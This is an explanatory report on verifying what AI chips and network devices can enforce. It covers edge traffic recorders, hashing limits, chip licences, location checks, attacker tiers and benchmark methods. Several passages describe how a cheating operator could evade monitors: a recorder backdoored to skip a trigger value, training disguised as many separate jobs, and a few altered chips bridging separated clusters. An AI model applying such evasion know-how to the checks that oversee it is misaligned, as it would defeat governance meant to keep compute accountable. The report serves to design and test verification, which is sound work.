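# Hardware verification for AI security: how to test what chips and network devices can enforce, and at what speed

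## Devices, claims and the parties who must trust them

Hardware verification for AI security means finding out whether a physical device can do what a security or governance plan requires. The devices include the chips that train and run AI models, the network equipment around them, and boxes and enclosures that engineers propose to add. Verification is meant to help governments keep advanced chips out of certain countries, companies prevent thieves from copying their models, and states that sign an AI agreement check whether the other side is keeping it.

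One such claim is that a box at the edge of a data centre can record everything that leaves it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for such a box, which would store a short fingerprint of the traffic instead of the traffic itself. The paper's example is a site with 100,000 accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs). If all of them answer customers' questions at full capacity, about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) leave the site each second, slightly more than can be carried by three of the 100-gigabit-per-second links that typically connect a data centre to the outside world.

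The volume of data is manageable on paper, but can the device handle all of it at that speed without losing any? Does it still work when the data centre's owner is trying to fool it, and does it matter whether that owner is a company or a government? If it failed, how would anyone know? Cankaya and colleagues answer some of these questions by calculation and by pointing to similar equipment already in use. They have not built the device, and they write that the design still needs empirical validation.

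### From the chip to the edge of the building

How much traffic a device must handle depends on where it sits in the data centre. In the GB300 NVL72, a current machine from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, each server is a tray holding four GPUs and two ordinary processors, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*. Eighteen trays make a rack of 72 GPUs. NVLink, NVIDIA's own short-range connection, links every GPU in the rack to every other, so software can treat the 72 as one large unit. Network adapters and switches join racks into a pod. For Vera Rubin, the successor to the GB300, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) puts the pod at 40 racks. The data centre's internal network connects the pods, and routers at its edge connect it to the outside.

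The links get slower with every step outward. Speeds in the table are per GPU, in terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) per second, with both directions of a link added together.

| Link | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to its own memory | 8 | 19.2 |
| GPU to other GPUs in the rack (NVLink) | 1.8 | 3 |
| GPU to the network beyond the rack | about 0.2 | 0.45 |

The first GB300 figure is NVIDIA's listed memory bandwidth for the whole rack, up to 576 terabytes per second, divided by the number of GPUs. The Vera Rubin figures are the manufacturer's specifications from NVIDIA's current product page, and they can change. In September 2026, NVIDIA lowered the memory bandwidth from 22 terabytes per second and the NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 terabytes per second without an announcement, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026).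 A monitoring device sized from an older version of the page would therefore be designed for the wrong bandwidth.

Traffic per GPU is far lower at the edge of the site. An estimated 40 gigabytes a second, spread over 100,000 GPUs, is 0.4 megabytes a second for each, or one twenty-millionth of what a GB300 GPU can exchange with its own memory. The comparison is rough because it sets actual traffic, estimated for chips older than the GB300, against a peak speed, and it covers only a site that serves text to customers. Still, no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

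Network engineers call traffic between machines inside a data centre "east-west" and traffic between the data centre and the outside world "north-south". NVIDIA draws the boundary around the GPU cluster instead, so it counts traffic to storage in the same building as north-south. For example, each GB300 tray has adapters for 3,200 gigabits per second of east-west traffic and up to 400 of north-south traffic in NVIDIA's sense, but most of that north-south traffic may never leave the building. The rest of this report puts the boundary at the data centre's edge.

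A designer therefore has to trade coverage against speed. A device at the edge has a light load, but it can catch only results as they leave. As Cankaya and colleagues point out, it does nothing directly to stop a secret computation inside. A device on the east-west links could capture the data that chips exchange while they compute, but it would have to handle much higher speeds.

### Hashes, signatures and FPGAs

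A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits whether the input is a word or a year of traffic. The same input always gives the same output, but even the smallest change to the input gives an output that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from output to input, or to find two inputs that share an output. This makes a hash useful as a commitment. One party gives an auditor the hash today and keeps the data. If the auditor asks for the data next year, they can hash what they receive, and a match shows that it is the original.

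Although a hash cannot be reversed, anyone can try to recover the original text by hashing guesses until one matches. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of around 200,000. If each hash covers a single token, an auditor who has hashed the whole vocabulary in advance can read the entire output. Cankaya and colleagues calculated how much text each hash must cover to prevent this. A Bitcoin-mining chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second can make 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month, enough to try every sequence of three tokens. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, as in meaningful text, the same number of guesses covers sequences of almost seven tokens. The researchers suggest hashing ten tokens together, or a larger bundle of traffic.

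A digital signature ties a message to a signer. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a given message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A manufacturer can place a private key inside a chip, which can then sign statements that others can verify remotely. The signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly this message. The message may still be false, and an attacker who has extracted the key from the chip can sign anything.

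A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. An ordinary processor works through a list of instructions, whereas an engineer can configure an FPGA with many parallel copies of a circuit for one task, such as hashing, and stream data through them. This makes FPGAs well suited to work at line rate, the full speed of a link with nothing dropped. Cankaya and colleagues report that FPGA network cards and taps on the market run at 10 to 400 gigabits per second, and that the German stock exchange uses dozens of them. They also see a security advantage, since a saboteur at the factory cannot know what circuit the chip will later hold. This advantage is limited, partly because the input and output connections stay in fixed places.

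### Enforce, detect, attest

A device *enforces* a rule if it makes a breach impossible, or too slow to be worthwhile. It *detects* a breach if it reveals the breach to someone other than the rule-breaker. It *attests* if it signs a statement about itself, such as its identity or the software it runs. Proposals for one of these often use language that suggests another.

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes how a smuggler reportedly got 2,400 AI chips into China. He bought them through a Malaysian shell company and placed them as a decoy in a data centre in Malaysia, where inspectors would find them, before sending them on to China.

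One form of enforcement is to give each chip a licence that it uses up as it computes, and to make the chip slow down or switch off when the licence runs out. The chip does not need to determine its location, because the exporter can stop a smuggled chip by declining to renew its licence. The smuggler still gets whatever computing the last licence allowed. If he finds a way around the licence check, he gets all of the chip's computing, and the mechanism itself does not alert anyone.

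Suppose that servers in known locations periodically message each chip and use the delay of its reply to calculate the farthest away it could be. This is detection, because chips moved from Malaysia to China would still run just as well, but an official would learn that they had moved, or at least that they had stopped replying, which could also mean a power cut. Repeated checks would improve on the inspectors' visit, which could show only where the chips were that day.

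In the third version, attestation, the chip only signs a statement of its identity and location. The statement has no effect unless someone asks for it, and its reliability depends on how the chip learned its location and whether its signing key is still secure. Attestation is mostly a component of the other two versions. For example, the distance check needs a signed reply because otherwise any computer in Malaysia could answer in place of the missing chip.

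The literature does not use these words uniformly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to another's actions, which is much broader than a chip's signed statement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate verification from enforcement, as in nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states. Some hardware would both verify and enforce by refusing to run forbidden computations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues advise caution with such hardware and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, because whoever can switch off another country's chips holds considerable power.

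### Two parties who distrust each other

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The *prover* operates the hardware and makes a claim about it, and the *verifier* checks the claim. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that under a treaty each state may have to be both prover and verifier at once.

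The verifier worries that the prover, which owns the building and employs the staff, can open the device unobserved. The prover worries that the device is spying on it. CNAS cites the precedent of the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which was supposed to increase security but contained a back door through which officials could read private data. Harack and colleagues call the resulting problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state must be open to show compliance but sees that openness as a danger.

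In the edge recorder, each side supplies the components its own security depends on and monitors the components the other side supplies. Only hashes go to the verifier, over a dedicated optical fibre. A passive glass splitter diverts part of the light to the prover, who can then confirm that the fibre carries nothing else. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, but both must trust that data has no other way out of the building, which the design leaves to physical monitoring.

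The same limit applies to any single device. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four checks: that the prover describes its declared computations truthfully, that those computations have the required properties, that known data centres run nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. A prover who wants to cheat will pick the weakest check. If three of the checks would each catch a cheat 99 per cent of the time and the fourth 20 per cent of the time, a prover who knows this has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. This calculation does not cover a prover who spreads small violations over several checks.

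### How strong an attacker

No claim about security means much until it names an opponent. Three rough tiers are enough for most of the devices at issue here.

A commercial firm has money and skilled engineers, but it also has a reputation to protect, assets a court can seize, and employees who may talk, so a moderate chance of discovery may be enough to deter it from cheating. A non-state group, such as a smuggling ring or a criminal gang, has less equipment and less to lose. CNAS estimates that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up online, while investigators may need years to expose it. A state can spend what it likes and wait. It may be able to interfere with equipment before delivery, and on its own territory it decides who enters the building.

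An attacker's access to a device matters as well as its resources. A firm that runs its own data centre can take its time examining a monitoring device under a microscope, while a foreign intelligence service working over the internet cannot. The same device can therefore pass a test against one opponent and fail against another. CNAS notes that the security mechanisms in commercial chips generally were not designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, lets two parties run agreed code on private data without showing each other the data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly judges that it can already support some forms of verification, but that its secrecy is unlikely to hold against everything a state can do. That level of protection may be enough for a bank that rents computers, but it would not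 satisfy two rival governments.

### The same devices under three uses

The adversary differs from one use to another. In export control, the suspected party holds the chip, often through a shell company, and the verifier is far away. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but according to CNAS, exporters and officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip after export. The restrictions therefore apply to whole countries, including harmless buyers. Licences and location checks are meant to make the restrictions narrower and harder to evade.

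The party that wants to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is usually the data centre's operator, and the opponent is an intruder or a disloyal employee. At 40 gigabytes a second, an attacker could copy a one-terabyte model in 25 seconds, which is why there is interest in limiting how fast data can leave. Research on protecting weights may also help secure governance mechanisms, and vice versa, because, as CNAS observes, both face much the same attacks.

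Agreements between states are the hardest case because they involve the strongest opponents and neither side trusts the other. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful about the long run, but they expect that cheaters could get around both on-chip features and external monitoring devices until research advances substantially. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports sharper disagreement among experts about hardware suitable for agreements between states. The most optimistic think it could be in production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

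## What counts as evidence that a mechanism is feasible

Some of this disagreement may be about what "feasible" means. Two experts who agree on every fact about a device can still disagree about whether it is feasible if one has a cooperative company in mind and the other a hostile state. A testable claim must state what the device does, how fast it does it, what it costs, and which attacker it withstands. For the edge recorder, the full claim would be that a box with a stated price can fingerprint everything leaving the data centre at 320 gigabits per second, while the government that owns the building tries to slip data past it.

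A claim that lacks one of the parts can be true and still mislead. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts power monitoring among the methods that are ready for use, because data centres already meter their electricity and a large training run draws a lot of it for a long time. But a power reading alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation, and Ansari knows of no published study of how often the method would raise a false alarm. Power monitoring is therefore feasible for detecting a large computing site, but not yet for establishing what the site computes.

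Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, could in theory verify some claims about AI with no new hardware, but that doesn't show they are feasible in practice. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. They propose instead a guarantee processor, an auditable chip that sits beside an accelerator and checks what goes in and out. According to Ansari, nobody has yet published how much performance would be lost by passing all of an accelerator's data through such a chip.

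The number of transistors a mechanism needs also depends on the attacker it must stop. One design for chips that stop working without a licence spreads 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they use at most 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. Ansari thinks this allowance is tight once each circuit also needs defences against someone who measures its power use or disturbs its voltage, so the half per cent figure applies to a weaker attacker.

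### Grades of evidence

Evidence about a device can be a bound from physics, a calculation from data sheets, a bench measurement, a working prototype, an attack by independent experts, or use in the field. Each usually takes more effort than the one before, but effort is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is. A bound from physics takes the least effort, and no attacker can get around it.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply to a message arrives within 10 milliseconds, whatever sent it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back. This limit applies to a state as much as to a smuggler. It doesn't show that anyone can build a system that makes this measurement reliably.

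A calculation from data sheets uses published figures to estimate whether a design is feasible, as the traffic estimate for the edge recorder does. If the calculation shows that a device would be a thousand times too slow, its designer needs no further evidence to reject the design. A favourable result is weaker evidence, because a data sheet lists each component's best performance and omits how components slow each other down. The published figures can also change, as NVIDIA's did in September 2026.

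In a bench test, an engineer runs one component and measures, for example, how many gigabits per second an FPGA hashes and how much power it draws. This replaces the manufacturer's number with a measured one, but only for that component and the inputs the engineer chose.

A working prototype reveals problems that arise only when the components are combined. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which reports on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, discusses a proposal to let a fixed set of chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything else. Chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to keep replacing them, so the mechanism needs a secure way to admit new chips to the set. How to do that is still an open question. This problem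 would show up in a prototype that ran for some months, but not in a bench test. A prototype shows only that the mechanism works when nobody involved is trying to defeat it.

If independent experts break a device, its security claim is false for any attacker with the same skills, time and access. If they fail, the device has withstood only that team with that equipment, and a better-funded team may still succeed. As a caution, Ansari cites the series of flaws that researchers found in SGX, a protected mode that shields code from the machine's owner, when Intel was already selling processors with it. A report of a failed attack is weak evidence unless it states how long the attackers had, how much they could spend, whether they could open the device and whether they had seen the design.

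Field use exposes a mechanism to years of wear, careless staff and real opponents. CNAS (2024) notes that Apple's iPhones rely on a hardware mechanism to keep out unauthorised apps, and that Google uses one to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Such mechanisms therefore work at scale in commercial products. This evidence applies only partly to a treaty, because a government hiding a training run would own the chips being checked and want the check to fail, whereas Google wants the checks on its own chips to work. Field use also reveals only the breaches that somebody notices.

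### Typical loads and chosen ones

Unlike a performance test, which uses a typical load, a security test measures how a device copes with the worst load an opponent can devise. Some software classifiers recognise AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity. According to Ansari, they have identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, but the users were cooperative. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on users who disguise their work. O'Gara and colleagues expect such users to add irrelevant computation, or to split a job among several data centres or cloud companies. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs.

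Even with honest users, the 95 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of jobs are AI training. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of training jobs and 5 per cent of other jobs, and one job in a hundred is AI training. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would flag 95 of the 100 training jobs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six flags would be false alarms.

For accidental failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a device that has passed every trial. If a device fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, that chance is 5 per cent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* and ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can therefore put the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a device with a higher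 rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. Three hundred trials without a failure put the rate below 1 per cent, and showing that it is below one in a million takes three million.

The trials have to be independent, but network equipment tends to lose packets in bursts, when its memory fills up. At 40 gigabytes a second, in packets of 1,500 bytes, about 27 million packets would pass the edge recorder every second. Because of the bursts, a one-second test without a loss is closer to one trial than to 27 million. It therefore doesn't show that the loss rate is below one in nine million, as it would if each packet were an independent trial.

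The rule fails against an opponent, because an opponent does not choose inputs at random. A saboteur could build a recorder that stops recording when it sees one particular 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, so random tests will practically never hit the right one. After a billion clean trials, the tester would correctly put the failure rate on random inputs below three in a billion, but the saboteur, who knows the number, could get past every recorder of that design every time. Teams of attackers are not random trials either. If ten teams have failed to break a device, an eleventh may still have more than a 30 per cent chance of breaking it, since it may have better equipment and may have read the other teams' reports.

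Random sampling is useful when the verifier draws the sample. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, the operator has altered 100 of them, and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. If the inspectors can recognise an altered chip, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whichever 100 the operator altered. If the operator has altered only two chips, the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

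Feasibility therefore depends heavily on how many chips a cheat has to alter. Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly open and modify thousands of chips one by one. That argument holds for rules that a cheat can break only by altering every chip, such as a licence on each one. But if a rule limits how many chips may train a model together, O'Gara and colleagues describe how a few altered devices might be enough to carry training results between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

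### Twenty mechanisms on a readiness scale

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity on the technology readiness level (TRL) scale, which began at NASA and runs from 1 (a principle on paper) to 9 (a system proven in use). Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reduced the scale to four grades and applied them to 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI computing.

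| Grade | TRL | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by reply delay |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but no working prototype | Compute meters on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, off-switches |
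| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to a device | Training runs that several governments must jointly unlock |

Ansari based the grades on a review of literature published between 2022 and 2026, ran no tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari puts six mechanisms at the core of treaty verification, and four of them require R&D: on-chip compute meters, proof of training, guarantee processors and off-switches. The other two are physical inspection, which is deployable now, and controls on the chipmaking supply chain, some of which are already in force.

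Ansari acknowledges that the grades are one author's judgement rather than an expert panel's, that the engineering figures are as reported by others, and that secret work by governments or chip companies may be further along.

Another problem is that the scale measures maturity without accounting for attackers, so a product can reach level 9 and still fall to an opponent its makers never considered. Ansari addresses this by giving some mechanisms two grades. For instance, signed statements from chips are near-term if they build on existing commercial features, but require R&D if they have to withstand a state that holds the chip. Quoting only the better grade omits this dependence on the attacker.

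For states, Ansari would accept a device that can be broken, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors could find later, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs of interference. In an attack test, a team would then defeat the device only if it broke in and also hid the damage. This approach depends on inspectors having access to the building. For firms and criminal groups, Ansari would aim to make cheating cost more than complying.

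### How long development would take

Ansari takes the main timeline from a January 2024 CNAS report by Aarne and colleagues. They estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would need about 4 more years to spread widely enough. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, which Ansari gives as "6-8+ years". If development had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the mechanisms would be widespread enough between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari expects that governments can impose such mechanisms only while a handful of companies make all the advanced chips, and that this leverage could fade by about 2032 (pessimistically) or 2036 (optimistically).

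A forum post from early 2026, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, draws different numbers from the same CNAS report. It says chip makers could add basic functions to existing chips within months by updating firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Chips that resist tampering by a state would take 4 to 8 years to develop, not counting the time needed for them to come into wide use. These numbers probably differ from Ansari's because the post specifies the attacker and Ansari's summary of the timeline doesn't. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) gives some support to the shorter estimate. It describes a licence that existing chips might be able to support within a year, but only if they already have certain security features, which the paper calls relatively common.

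Estimates also differ in the endpoint they use. Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme costing around $30 million, close to the most optimistic view in the UN brief. But the brief's view covers production at scale, while Ammann and Dalrymple aim for a mature prototype at readiness level 5 or 6, which industry would then have to finish and adopt. The forum post estimates the time to wide use. It subtracts a year from the CNAS figure for progress since 2024, an adjustment it presents as quite uncertain, and adds 3 to 5 years for replacing the chips in major data centres. This gives 6 to 12 years for tamper-proof chips. The post estimates that add-ons fitted to existing machines, which would only reveal tampering, could be widespread in 3 to 8 years.

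Other specialists are more reluctant to name a date. Baker and colleagues, drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, found a plausible way to address every implementation problem they identified, but many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". They therefore call for pilot programmes and deliberate attacks on the technologies. They expect whistleblower schemes and staff interviews to be ready much sooner because these need little new technology. O'Gara and colleagues write that cost, effects on operations and lead time, among other things, still need investigation. They give no number, perhaps because their workshop went through the possible attacks on each mechanism one by one.

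All of these figures are judgements, not extrapolations from a record of similar devices that engineers have built, attacked and repaired. Most of the mechanisms have no such record yet.

### Who builds and tests

The hardware evidence for the guarantee processor appears to go no further than an early prototype. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that projects to develop the processor received about $4 million in November 2024 and that their engineers demonstrated an early prototype that month. By early 2026, though, the post's author knew of no active project and thought progress had stalled because this kind of security is expensive and brings in little revenue. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated the full design or tested it against physical attack.

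The same post names two start-ups. Tamper Sec is developing physical protection that fits existing servers, and Earendil is working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. The author found little public information about how secure either product is, so outsiders cannot yet rate either one.

The UK government is also funding hardware testing, though not necessarily security testing. techUK's *Government announces UK AI hardware plan* describes a £20 million expansion, announced in June 2026, of the Scaling Inference Lab. The British research agency ARIA runs the lab with CommonAI, and hardware companies will be able to use it to demonstrate how their products perform in live AI servers. Such tests could provide evidence of a monitoring device's speed, and perhaps some evidence of its cost. They wouldn't show whether the device can withstand an attacker unless someone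 also paid a team to try to break it.

The new Hardware AI Governance Lab at Oxford works more directly on this subject. Its host, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says the lab will turn governance ideas into hardware designs and then early prototypes, including some for agreements between states that have little trust in each other. The lab expects to release its first design profile in late 2026, and does not appear to have done so by early October. Its members include Cankaya, Harack and Trager, and it may well end up building their proposals. They are well placed to make prototypes, but people outside the lab will have to test those prototypes by attacking them.

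## How fast a network device can inspect, hash or filter traffic

Speed is the easiest claim about a monitoring device to test, because network engineers have had standard ways to measure it since the 1990s. They use four quantities. *Throughput* is the most data a device can handle per second without losing any, and *packet rate* is the number of packets it can handle per second. *Latency* is how long it delays each packet. *Loss* is the share of packets it drops at a given load.

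A device can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the edge of a data centre would hold packets back and release them on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can signal through their timing. In one example, it would hold them for 10 milliseconds. On a full link of 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), buffering the packets this long takes 125 megabytes of memory, but it need not reduce throughput or lose packets. A chatbot's user, who already waits 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token, would barely notice the delay, but two GPUs that have to exchange results many times for every token could hardly work together with such a delay between them.

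Throughput and packet rate can also diverge. Hashing takes time for every byte, while reading an address or looking up a connection takes time for every packet, however small. On a full Ethernet link, the number of packets is:

packets per second = link speed in bits per second ÷ (8 × (packet size in bytes + 20))

Each Ethernet packet takes up 20 bytes more than its own length on the link, because an 8-byte signal precedes it and a compulsory 12-byte gap follows it. The smallest packets Ethernet allows are 64 bytes, so each takes up 84. At 100 Gb/s, they arrive at a rate of 100,000,000,000 ÷ (8 × 84), or about 148.8 million a second, which leaves the device 6.7 nanoseconds for each. The largest standard packets, of 1,518 bytes, arrive at only 8.1 million a second on the same link.

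This difference could make the hashing design in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026), a longer study by the lead author of the gateway paper, too slow for small packets. The design puts twelve hashing circuits on one FPGA, each running at 34 Gb/s, for a total of about 410 Gb/s. The circuits use SHA-3, a more recent standard than SHA-256. The 256-bit version of SHA-3 processes data in 136-byte blocks, and a packet with only a few bytes of data still takes up a whole block. Twelve circuits can process about 375 million blocks a second, but a 400 Gb/s link filled with the smallest packets delivers 595 million packets a second. An FPGA that hashed every packet separately would therefore fall behind, even though its total throughput exceeds 400 Gb/s. Hashing packets in groups solves the problem, since a hundred of the smallest packets contain only about 600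 bytes of data, or five blocks. Cankaya and colleagues recommend larger groups anyway, to stop the verifier from guessing the text.

### Bench tests

Engineers measure these limits with a traffic generator, a machine that sends numbered packets into a device and checks which ones come out. The usual procedure comes from Bradner and McQuaid (1999), in *Benchmarking Methodology for Network Interconnect Devices*, better known as RFC 2544. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it. Its main tests are these:

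| Test | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Sends packets at a fixed rate for at least 60 seconds, and tries a lower rate if any go missing | Fastest rate without loss |
| Latency | Tags one packet a minute into a two-minute stream at that rate, at least 20 times | Average delay |
| Loss | Starts at the link's full speed and comes down in steps | Share of packets lost at each rate |
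| Bursts | Sends packets with the shortest permitted gaps, in longer and longer bursts | Longest burst without loss |
| Recovery | Overloads the device for at least 60 seconds, then halves the rate | Time until losses stop |

The tester repeats the tests with packets of seven sizes, from 64 to 1,518 bytes, which helps show what limits the device. If it loses only small packets, the work per packet is probably too slow. If it loses only large ones, the work per byte is the more likely cause, because the link spends less of its time on gaps between large packets and so carries more bytes per second.

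For devices that filter traffic, Bradner and McQuaid add a test with one rule and another with 25 rules, the first 24 of which match none of the test packets. In the 25-rule test, the device has to check nearly the whole list for every packet, unless it organizes its rules more efficiently. An opponent would choose to send similar traffic, but the document generally does not address security, and its tests use regular streams of harmless packets.

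The tests also count only the packets that come out of a device. This is enough for a switch, whose job is to pass packets on, but a recorder might pass on every packet and fail to hash some of them. To test a recorder, the tester would have to hash the same packets independently and compare the results.

Figures on a data sheet can differ from measured ones for several reasons. Bradner and McQuaid complain that vendors engage in "specsmanship", and say an advertised throughput figure must include the packet size, the link's theoretical limit at that size, and the protocol. They expect a vendor who wants a single figure to use the smallest packets, which are usually the hardest case. A figure of "100 Gb/s" with no packet size may be true only for large packets. The maker may also have switched off functions that the buyer needs, or added both directions of a link together, as NVIDIA does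 for NVLink. Latency has two accepted definitions, one timed from the first bit of a packet and the other from the last. For a 1,518-byte packet at 100 Gb/s, timing from the last bit gives a result 121 nanoseconds lower.

### Bursts

*LAN Switch Benchmarking Methodology* (Mandeville and Perser, 2000) extended these procedures to switches, and *Updates for the Back-to-Back Frame Benchmark in RFC 2544* (Morton, 2021) revised the burst test. But traffic in an AI cluster is unlike the traffic these tests were designed for. During training, thousands of GPUs compute for a while and then all send their results at once, so a link can be idle one moment and overloaded the next.

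*Benchmarking Methodology for AI Training Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests for the networks used in AI training. It is a working draft by engineers at Cisco, Huawei, Apple and a consultancy, and has no official standing at the IETF so far. In one test, 2 to 32 machines send to a single port at the same time, and the tester lengthens the burst until a packet is lost.

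A test that sends a steady stream would miss data loss caused by short bursts. If 32 machines each send at 400 Gb/s to one port that can pass on only 400 Gb/s, the excess 12.4 terabits per second (Tb/s) has to wait in the switch's memory. If the switch has 32 megabytes for this, it fills them in 21 microseconds. One such burst a second would bring the switch to the point of losing data, yet use less than 0.1 per cent of the port's capacity, averaged over the second.

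The draft also requires a traffic generator that counts every lost packet and is accurate to 100 nanoseconds. It adds a 24-hour test under load, which could reveal faults that a one-minute trial would miss. Because artificial traffic may not behave like real traffic, Calabria and colleagues want testers to check some results on a working cluster and investigate differences of more than 10 per cent.

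A network can reach high throughput while still losing packets. *Validating and Tuning High-Throughput Ethernet Fabrics for AI and HPC*, by Bortok and Sheth, lists measurements from Keysight, a company that sells traffic generators, for three runs in which every participant sends data to every other. The network reached 87, 95 and 96 per cent of its ideal speed. The third run had the best throughput, but it was the only one in which participants had to resend packets, 10,257 in total. It was also a smaller exchange, with 8 participants instead of 32. A cluster can recover by resending lost packets, but a recorder that received only a copy of the traffic would have an incomplete record.

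*Assessing AI storage communication performance at scale* (Pullela and Tavares, 2025), by two of Bortok and Sheth's colleagues, recommends testing traffic at the edge of the site with encrypted connections, a range of applications and simulated attacks, and keeping the RFC 2544 tests for traffic inside the data centre. It would be sensible to run both sets of tests on an edge recorder, because a flood of small packets is one of the simpler ways to overload it.

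### A recorder for 200,000 GPUs

How much traffic would an edge recorder face? Cankaya starts from a pod of 256 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs in 32 servers and from speeds that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its own service. DeepSeek uses some servers to read prompts and others to write answers. In the same proportion, 26 of the 32 servers would write, each at 14,800 tokens a second, which makes about 385,000 tokens a second for the pod. When a service streams its answers, it typically wraps every token in a message with an identifier, a time and the model's name. Cankaya allows 250 bytes for the message:

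385,000 × 250 bytes = 96 megabytes per second = 0.77 Gb/s

A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such pods, so about 600 Gb/s would leave it. To allow for other kinds of traffic, Cankaya multiplies this by 100 and gets 60 Tb/s. If one FPGA can handle 400 Gb/s, the site needs 150 of them. Each has a transceiver, which converts between light and electrical signals, on either side, so there are 300 of those:

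150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre of this size, from the same type of pod. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $9.3 billion. The recorder's parts would add about 0.01 per cent to that cost.

The earlier estimate by Cankaya and colleagues, 320 Gb/s for 100,000 GPUs, is nearly the same per GPU. This is weak confirmation, because both estimates use DeepSeek's figures. Both also leave out packet headers. If every token travels in its own packet, the headers, checksum and gap between packets add at least 78 bytes per token. This raises the pod's traffic from 0.77 to 1.0 Gb/s and the estimate for 100,000 GPUs from 320 to about 445 Gb/s, which would require five 100 Gb/s links. But sending one token per message is about as inefficient as a service can be. Sending ten tokens per message would cut the traffic by almost nine tenths.

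Three other assumptions could matter more. The first is that the site serves only text. In Cankaya's experiments, image generation produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model. That comparison seems to count only the text itself, at about 4 bytes a token. The estimate already allows 250 bytes a token, so a site that made only images would send out about five times as much data as the site in the example.

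The example also ignores bulk transfers, such as backups or training data. If the site trained a model jointly with another data centre and sent it 2 terabytes of updates every second (a trillion two-byte numbers), this would add 16 Tb/s. Newer chips also generate output faster than Hopper GPUs. The table shows the effect if each GPU produced ten times as much.

| Change to the example | Traffic leaving the site |
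|---|---|
| None | 0.6 Tb/s |
| Images instead of text | 2.9 Tb/s |
| 2 terabytes of updates a second on top | 16.6 Tb/s |
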